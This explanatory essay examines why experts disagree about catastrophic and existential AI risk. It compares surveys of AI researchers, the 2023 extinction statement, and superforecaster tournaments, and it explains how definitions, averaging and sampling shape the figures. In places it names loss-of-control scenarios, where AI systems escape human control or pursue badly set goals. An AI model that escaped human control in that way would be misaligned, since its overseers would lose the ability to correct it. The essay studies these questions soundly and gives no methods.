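# Expert disagreement about catastrophic AI risk, and the gap between worry and the ability to act

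## What is in dispute and how expert opinion is measured

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence leads to the death or ruin of a large share of humanity. People could use AI as a weapon, AI systems could escape human control, or societies could come to depend on AI in ways that go badly wrong. Specialists disagree widely about how large the chance is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, puts it at effectively zero.

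Those two are outliers, but other experts also disagree widely. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to shape, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that opinion on the likelihood of humans losing control of AI "varies greatly". Some of the experts they cite consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to need attention, given how bad it would be. Part of this variation is real disagreement about machines and the future, and part comes from people using the same words for different questions and from the way surveys collect and average the answers.

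### Four questions that people run together

People arguing about AI risk tend to mix four questions: how likely an AI catastrophe is; whether a chance of that size deserves concern now, given everything else that does; what governments, companies and researchers should do about it; and whether any one person can make a difference. Answering one of these questions settles little about the others.

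Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5 per cent. Ana finds this unacceptable, since nobody would board an aeroplane with those odds of crashing. Ben is less concerned, because he thinks harms that people can count today matter more than a risk estimated from so little evidence. Even if Ben came to share Ana's concern, they could disagree about policy. Ana wants governments to stop companies from training larger models, while Ben expects a halt in one country to hand the lead to another and would rather fund safety research. If Ben came to want the same law as Ana, they could still disagree about whether writing to her member of parliament would help, because Ben expects the letter to be ignored.

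Of the 111 AI researchers and engineers who answered Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two shares add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a person can think that others exaggerate a danger and still want someone to work on it. But a journalist who cited only one of the figures could describe the same people as either worried or dismissive.

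### What the terms mean

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is roughly an AI able to do most mental work as well as people can, but each study defines it differently. Bengio and colleagues mean a system that equals or beats human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Field asked about systems that do scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, avoided the term so that respondents would not associate the questionnaire with a particular camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Someone could expect a machine to match a typical human decades before it beats the best scientists, and so give very different dates in two surveys without contradiction.

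*Superintelligence* means an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. In the glossary by Bengio and colleagues, those intentions may belong to a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole. For example, an AI that helps its user build a weapon is aligned with that user but with almost no one else.

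Studies also differ on how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10 per cent of the world's population but leaves recovery possible. Their examples include mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies, so an AI catastrophe by their definition need not involve any deaths. Other studies count only deaths, so a probability of catastrophe cannot be interpreted without knowing which threshold it refers to.

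*Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. It differs from other risks because humanity could not recover and learn from the mistake. Grey and Segerie include a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove, so this category too covers more than death.

The informal term *p(doom)* means a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It began as shorthand on internet forums and became widely known in 2023. It is useful in conversation but a poor measurement, because the answer depends on what "doom" includes and whether the person assumes that AGI will be built. Someone who expects people to survive in comfort while machines make every important decision might say 5 per cent if "doom" means only extinction, or 90 per cent if it also covers this outcome. If the chance of anyone building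 AGI this century is 50 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe once it exists is 10 per cent, the overall chance from AGI is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. Two people who agree on these probabilities could still answer 5 and 10 per cent, because one of them assumes without saying so that AGI will be built.

### Who counts as an expert

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must become capable enough to undermine human control, they must have some tendency to use their abilities that way, and people must deploy them where they have the access to do harm. No single profession covers all three. Researchers who publish on machine learning know how capabilities grow. Safety specialists study whether systems behave as intended. Deployment depends on firms, regulators and armies, which economists, political scientists and other social scientists study. Staff at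 the AI laboratories see new models first, but the laboratories also pay their salaries. Forecasters, including the "superforecasters" with proven records in prediction tournaments, know how to turn patchy evidence into probabilities, but most of their practice is on subjects such as elections and wars.

These groups are also self-selected. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* lists several reasons to expect inflated risk estimates. The belief that AI can change the world draws people into AI research, and anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful will naturally take its dangers seriously. Among safety specialists, a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment. The forecasting community also overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI.

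These are fair points, but selection can also lower the estimates of risk. People who think AI may end the world have good reason not to work on it, and AI developers have a motive to believe their work is safe. Nobody has measured whether the upward or downward effect is larger.

The groups still differed clearly. Field's respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. On the claim that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. But the safety group had only about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. The averages are therefore good evidence that the choice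 of group matters, but weak evidence of what safety researchers in general believe.

### Median and mean

Even with the right people and a clear question, someone has to boil the answers down to a number. Suppose nine experts give these probabilities of catastrophe, in per cent:

0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 70, 90

The *median* is the middle answer, with as many answers below it as above, and here it is 3 per cent. The *mean* is the ordinary average, the sum divided by the number of people, which here is 180 ÷ 9, or 20 per cent. So "the typical expert says 3 per cent" and "experts on average say 20 per cent" describe the same nine people, though none of them gave an answer near 20 per cent. Two high answers account for nearly all of the difference. Without them, the mean is just under 3 per cent.

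The median and the mean are both legitimate summaries. The median better describes what a middling expert thinks, and it would stay at 3 if the most worried person moved from 90 to 10. The mean is useful to someone who has no idea which of the nine to trust. If they gave each an equal chance of being right, they would have to put the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent. However, one or two extreme answers can change the mean a lot, so it is best to see both figures, along with how many people gave high answers.

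### From early warnings to the first surveys

Bengio and colleagues trace the worry that machines might escape human control to three founding figures in computing, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Good, a British mathematician, gave the idea its best-known form. In a passage that Gizmodo reprints, he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could design still better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". People who repeat the line often leave out its condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

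*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good was not simply a pessimist.

Specialists already disagreed about the risk from AI in the early 1970s. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll from that period of 67 British and American computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

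Müller and Bostrom's survey, from 2012 and 2013, shows how much the choice of experts and of average can affect the results. They wrote to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They asked by what year high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of existing. They also asked respondents to assume that it would exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

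| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The overall figure of 18 per cent depends heavily on who replied. Two thirds of the replies came from the two conference groups, whose events Müller and Bostrom had helped to organise or host. If "expert" means a heavily cited AI researcher, the relevant figure is 8 per cent. These figures are means, so one extreme answer can shift the result for a small group. In a group of 29, a single answer of 100 per cent adds more than three percentage points.

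The dates are skewed in the same way. Across all respondents, the median year was 2040, but the mean was 2081. The form accepted years from 2012 to 5000, so outliers could only make the mean later. Müller and Bostrom excluded people who ticked "never" from both figures.

Some experts refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If many sceptics felt the same, the survey missed them. To check for this problem, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses. These gave no sign that the majority who had not replied expected machine intelligence later than those who had, but three responses are too few to settle much.

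### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* put the worry on the front pages. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The heads of three leading laboratories also signed, namely Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified each signature by email or personal contact, and no leader of Meta had signed.

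The list showed that concern about extinction was not confined to the fringes of the field, but not how common it was, because a list of signatures, unlike a survey, doesn't count the people who would have said no. The sentence answers the question about concern. It gives no probability, date or policy, so people with very different estimates could sign it. The press release was less carefully worded, and its headline put the risk itself "on scale with nuclear war".

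Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They granted that recent advances had perhaps raised the probability of a rogue AI wiping out humanity, but denied that preventing it was a global priority, because a global priority must be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. Since most signatories evidently thought the danger was some way off, the three concluded that harms already under way should come first.

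The last step is weak, because a distant danger may need long preparation. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued this in the press release. He noted that the public gave pandemics little thought before COVID-19, and he called for institutions to be ready in advance. Lazar and colleagues also wanted new institutions, to reduce present harms and leave society better placed to meet later ones. But they did not want the heads of AI companies to shape the rules, because they expected regulation aimed at future rogue systems to entrench those companies' power.

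## What AI researchers say in surveys

Two teams have each surveyed thousands of AI researchers about the technology's dangers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, did so in October 2023, and newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. A team at University College London (UCL) followed in the summer of 2024 and reported that only 3 per cent of researchers worried most about existential risk. The first result sounds more alarming mostly because the teams asked different questions. They surveyed broadly similar people less than a year apart.

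### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the third round of a survey that began in 2016. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, paid those who took part, and received 2,778 replies.

Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The main one asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". The 1,321 respondents who got this question gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. The second version specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the third added a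 limit of 100 years.

Everyone received a fourth question, which asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. The term meant unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

| What respondents judged | Replies | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
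|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence, once it exists, turns out "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Newspaper reports left out much of this. The main question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and it set no deadline. The 5 per cent figure was the median answer, and nearly half the group answered 10 per cent or more.

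In the second row of the table, the median probability of extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind, but losing control is one of those advances' possible routes to extinction and cannot be more probable than all of them together. Respondents were randomly assigned their question, so the two groups should have held similar views. Part of the explanation is that people answer in round numbers. When 47 per cent of a group say 10 per cent or more, the median is 5 per cent, and when 51 per cent do, it rises to 10 per cent. A difference of four percentage points between the groups therefore doubled the median. Some of that difference may be due to chance, and some to the wording, since people often find an outcome more probable once they have heard how it might happen.

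Grace and colleagues found that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Fifty-five per cent attributed other people's fears largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, but 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. Field's much smaller survey also found both impatience with alarm and support for precaution.

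AI researchers split almost evenly on how fast AI should develop. Grace and colleagues asked what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose slower progress, 39 per cent chose faster progress, and 27 per cent chose the current speed. Only 5 per cent chose "much slower".

### The UCL survey of 2024

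In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), the UCL team of O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers what troubled them, because the team thought that asking for probabilities was a mistake. They took their sample from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal accepts them. They listed 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted there between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. Of those, 7,595 (7.6 per cent) started the survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The team analysed 4,260 completed forms, about three quarters of them from people in universities and research organisations.

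One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", with a blank box for the answer, and 3,718 people wrote something. The researchers read the replies and sorted them into 51 categories, with up to three for a single reply. These are some of the categories:

| Chief worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as crime | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
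| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype about AI | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

No single worry dominated, and more respondents cited hype than extinction. Respondents were positive about AI overall: 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks, 33 per cent saw them as equal, and 9 per cent saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). In an official 2023 survey of the British public, which O'Donovan and colleagues used for comparison, 28 per cent thought the risks were greater.

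The 3 per cent figure depends on how the team sorted the replies. They put a respondent who feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" in a separate category, with 1.0 per cent of replies, although AI Impacts had counted disempowerment together with extinction. Another, who wrote that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety", went into a general safety category with 1.6 per cent. Adding these two categories to existential risk and to alignment and control gives 10 per cent, about the same as malicious use, the largest single worry. The 10 per cent is an upper limit, because some replies may fall into two of the four categories and not everyone who mentions alignment has catastrophe in mind. Malicious use is also a mixed category, which would include both someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to engineer a virus and someone who fears blackmail.

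O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their data only partly support this, since 51 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent, against 1 per cent of those who disagreed) and less likely to worry most about hype (2 per cent, against 10 per cent). But most of those who agreed named something else, so a person's main worry is a poor guide to how powerful they expect AI to become.

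### How a researcher can give both answers

Suppose Maria, who works on image recognition, takes both surveys. AI Impacts asks for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. She doesn't know how it would happen but can't rule it out, so she writes 5 per cent. UCL asks what one thing worries her most. She writes "misuse by criminals", because she is almost certain that criminals will use AI to cheat people, and it has already happened to her father. Her answers are consistent because the surveys ask different questions.

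Now take 100 researchers with these views:

| Researchers | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Chief worry |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | Jobs or hype |
| 57 | 5% | Misuse or misinformation |
| 3 | 50% | Extinction |

The median probability is 5 per cent, because the 50th and 51st answers in order of size are both 5. Of the same group, 3 per cent worry most about extinction.

If the first 97 researchers instead all think extinction impossible, the median falls to zero, but the share who worry most about extinction stays at 3 per cent. The UCL figure is therefore equally consistent with almost everyone in the field seeing some danger and with almost nobody seeing any. To find out which is true, researchers have to be asked how probable they think extinction is.

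If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a 5 per cent chance of it amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than fraud or misinformation could plausibly cause. Anyone who really believed the 5 per cent and ranked their worries by expected deaths would put extinction first. Most researchers evidently don't. Perhaps they rank worries by how likely or how near the harm is, as people usually do. Perhaps the 5 per cent includes outcomes in which nobody dies, or disasters many centuries away. Or perhaps they wrote down 5 per cent because they had to put a number on a form, and never believed it the way they believe in the risk of fraud.

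AI Impacts' data favour the explanation that people rank worries by something other than expected deaths. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as fake videos, came top, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79 per cent. For dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73 per cent, the same as for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh in strength of concern. This order is much like UCL's, although it came from the same sample that gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction.

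### Whether the questions presuppose doom

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023. He declined after reading the questions, many of which he says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objects in particular to the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which many researchers doubt. He argues that this assumption would allow almost any result to support an alarming conclusion.

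The best-known figure, the 5 per cent median, comes from the main extinction question, which did not ask respondents to assume that such machines would exist. The objection that this assumption inflated the answers therefore doesn't apply to it. The question with five outcomes did ask for that assumption, but its mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9 per cent, against 16.2 per cent on the main extinction question. If the assumption had inflated the answers, the 9 per cent figure should have been the higher one.

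That comparison does partly support Dietterich's broader complaint, though. In the five-outcome question, respondents divided 100 per cent among outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to extinction. The main extinction question mentioned only the disaster. Respondents who saw the good outcomes alongside the bad ones gave the bad ones a lower probability on average. Both medians were 5 per cent, so the effect was mostly on the high answers, which makes the mean less trustworthy than the median.

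Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism", and that it left open what the imagined AI could do and when. He is right that respondents had to imagine the scenario themselves, so two people who both wrote 5 per cent may have had different events in mind. But a more specific question wouldn't necessarily produce lower numbers, since the version that named loss of control produced slightly higher ones.

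The dates AI researchers gave in the survey depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the answers should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The forecasts for tasks also varied with the form of the question. Respondents put the 50 per cent point 17 years away when asked for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and 34 years away when asked for the chance by a given year. Grace and colleagues report these differences themselves, and write that AI researchers are experts in AI research but may lack skill at forecasting.

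Estimates of the probability of extinction may depend just as much on how the question is asked. In a 2023 forecasting study, people who first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower than usual. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who means a tiny fraction of a per cent but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. She adds that, as far as she knows, nobody has replicated the effect, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who haven't. Her reply shows that respondents who wrote 5 probably meant 5, but not that they would have given the same answer if the question had been asked differently.

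O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL go further than Dietterich, rejecting the idea of treating researchers as people with special knowledge of the future. They say that a survey of probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion in the field, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an essay for Responsible AI UK, the team says its own survey is valuable for showing how researchers see present risks, not for its "predictive power".

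The last part of the criticism is unfair to AI Impacts, which also asked about inequality, bias, misinformation and other familiar harms. According to AI Impacts, half the respondents saw those questions before any mention of extinction. The two teams disagree less about predictive power than they seem to. Grace calls the numbers rough estimates and says they are no substitute for careful analysis, but she defends collecting them for two other reasons. First, the survey refuted the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which, if true, would be a good reason for everyone else to worry less. Second, governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology, and Grace would rather they knew what thousands of informed people guess.

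UCL's question was hardly neutral either, because respondents could name only one worry. A danger that everyone ranked second would have scored zero.

### Who answered and who refused

Some people distrust AI Impacts' results partly because of its funding. Scientific American reports that the group has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy. Grace replied that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that opinion within AI Impacts is more varied than people think. Neither the suspicion nor the reply helps much in judging the data. It is more useful to ask whether worried people were more likely to respond to the survey.

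AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the subject in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" and not mentioning risks. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions on extinction annoyed them. Grace works out the worst case, in which the least worried 5 per cent of respondents all dropped out and the least worried 5 per cent of the rest skipped the question. The true median would then be at what looks like the 45th percentile, where the answer is still 5 per cent.

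She also has a good test of whether people especially concerned about AI risk skewed the results. Some respondents said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so they are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey out of strong concern about AI risk. Their median was also 5 per cent.

Non-response is a bigger problem. Grace contrasts the 15 per cent response rate of her AI Impacts survey with 4 per cent for the UCL survey, while O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, report 7.6 per cent. Both UCL figures are correct. The 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4 per cent counts only the forms the team analysed, after it had removed about a fifth of the completed ones. The fairest comparison is of people who finished, which gives 14 per cent for AI Impacts and 5.3 per cent for UCL.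 AI Impacts did better, but most of the people it invited still did not respond.

On the question with five outcomes, 58 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 per cent. The median for all 20,000 people would be below 5 per cent if fewer than half of them held that view. Since respondents make up 15 per cent of the total, this would happen if fewer than about 49 per cent of the others held it ((50 − 0.15 × 58) ÷ 0.85). A gap of ten points between people who answered and people who didn't would therefore be enough to bring the median below 5 per cent, but it would take a far larger gap to bring it near zero.

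It is unclear whether a gap of that size is likely. Some sceptics, such as Dietterich, do refuse on principle. Grace guesses from a tiny informal poll that such people could be a tenth of those who didn't answer, though she doubts that there are so many. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not take up Grace's invitation because she generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She told Scientific American that busy senior people like her may be missing, and that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes. They had invited nobody from the ethics conferences, so they could not test whether leaving those researchers out affected the results. Some of the bias probably runs the other way, because people who had taken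 their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

Earlier surveys by other teams suggest that the true figure is low but not negligible. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2019 in which 524 researchers answered almost the same question, with five outcomes, and gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2 per cent. In another, from 2022, 36 per cent of 327 specialists in natural language processing agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is a large minority for such an extreme claim.

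UCL did not pay its respondents, and Grace notes that the team reports no attempt to measure whether people who ignored the survey had different views. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents are unlikely to be a perfect sample of the field. The finding that few researchers rank extinction first is therefore based on weaker sampling than the 5 per cent median, although the similar ranking in AI Impacts' data makes it easier to believe.

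Both samples are still far better than a self-selected audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, they answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' main question, and their mean answer was 50.5 per cent.

### Opinion since 2024

These answers predate the advances of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts collected its data in October 2023. UCL published its paper in March 2026, but its respondents had replied in the summer of 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but in the AI Impacts FAQ Grace describes the results as "coming soon". The 2023 figures remain the standard comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026)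 put the same extinction question to 241 AI models and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers from 2023.

In the earlier survey rounds, researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more pessimistic about where it would lead. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. The median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent in both years, as it had been in 2016, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

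Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35 per cent of respondents preferred slower progress. Opinion may have shifted considerably in three years, but the difference could also reflect who was surveyed and how the questions were worded. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect every project equally, so they had no reason to fear falling behind a rival. It also asked which pace would make them most optimistic, and somebody can prefer a slower pace without supporting a policy to impose it.

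MIT Sloan describes another recent study, in which 272 experts from a wider range of fields assessed AI risks by the Delphi method. Participants in a Delphi study usually see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. MIT Sloan reports that the experts placed catastrophic risks far above the levels that safety standards normally tolerate. They were specialists in AI risk and related subjects, so the result is weak evidence of what typical machine-learning researchers think.

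*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of companies that build frontier models, warns of "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it once AI systems automate AI research. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave an even chance that a similar argument was broadly correct, namely that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development. They did not ask it to slow development yet, so signing the statement does not show whether a person would have sided with the majority in the November survey.

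## What forecasters and safety specialists estimate

AI researchers may lack skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues admit. Superforecasters have that skill, at least for events a few months or years ahead. Safety specialists have thought longest about how AI could cause a catastrophe. The two groups' estimates differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. In a February 2026 survey, the median safety leader put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 at 25 per cent.

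### What a forecasting record can show

People who vote for or against a law on AI risk rely on a forecast, usually without stating it. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives this as a reason to collect explicit numbers. He compares the work to surveys of inflation forecasts, which economists have run since the 1960s. With explicit numbers, people who disagree about policy can at least say how far their own estimates are from a known starting point.

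Superforecasters are an obvious group to ask because their past forecasts have been checked for accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of them scored in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The rest earned the title on a public forecasting website. Their accuracy persisted over several years, so they weren't merely lucky.

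Forecasts of rare events are much harder to check than forecasts of common ones. If someone gives each of 100 events a 75 per cent chance, we can check whether about 75 happen. But suppose Carla gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance this year, Dev gives each 0.01 per cent, and none of them happens. If Carla's estimates are right, the chance of seeing no disasters was 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. If Dev's are right, it was 99.8 per cent. Somebody who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Dev by only 55 to 45, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100. It would take about 300 such forecasts, with no disasters, to favour Dev by 20 to 1.

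There will never be a track record to check for forecasts of human extinction. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) admitted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the usual format suits the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. Tetlock is the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous.

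His critics think a good record may even mislead. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), by a group of risk and insurance practitioners, points out that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable in 2008. A fund can make steady profits for years by accepting a small chance of a ruinous loss, and its record looks best just before that loss. A forecaster who always expects things to stay roughly the same could build a good record in the same way. The comparison doesn't show that superforecasters do this, but their scores on ordinary questions can't rule it out.

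### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They first made forecasts privately, then joined teams, argued online and revised their numbers. Teammates voted on whose explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash.

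The Institute also set aside money to reward accuracy on questions that would have answers by 2024 or 2030. It used a *proper scoring rule*, under which people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. One such rule sets a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 20 per cent chance can expect a penalty of 0.16 for forecasting 20 per cent (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2²), 0.20 for forecasting zero and 0.25 for forecasting 50 per cent.

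No such payment works for 2100, since few people care about ten dollars they might collect in 78 years. For these questions the Institute asked participants for their own view and also for a prediction of what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded the second answer. These are the median views on AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
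| AI causes human extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' 3 per cent covers extinction alone, whereas the 5 per cent median in the AI Impacts survey also covers permanent disempowerment. The gap between 3 and 0.38 per cent matters when estimating expected damage. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a tenfold difference in probability means a tenfold difference in expected damage, even when the two figures are only a few percentage points apart.

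Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about catastrophic risk in general. The median expert across all the subjects put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20 and 9 per cent. Superforecasters also differed widely among themselves. Excluding estimates of zero, their highest estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest.

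Both groups may have been unrepresentative. According to the tournament's report, 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts came disproportionately from a community that already worried about AI. Karger thinks the most worried experts may have stayed away, because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing a risk than estimating it. He also recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Those who took part may therefore have been more worried than most superforecasters.

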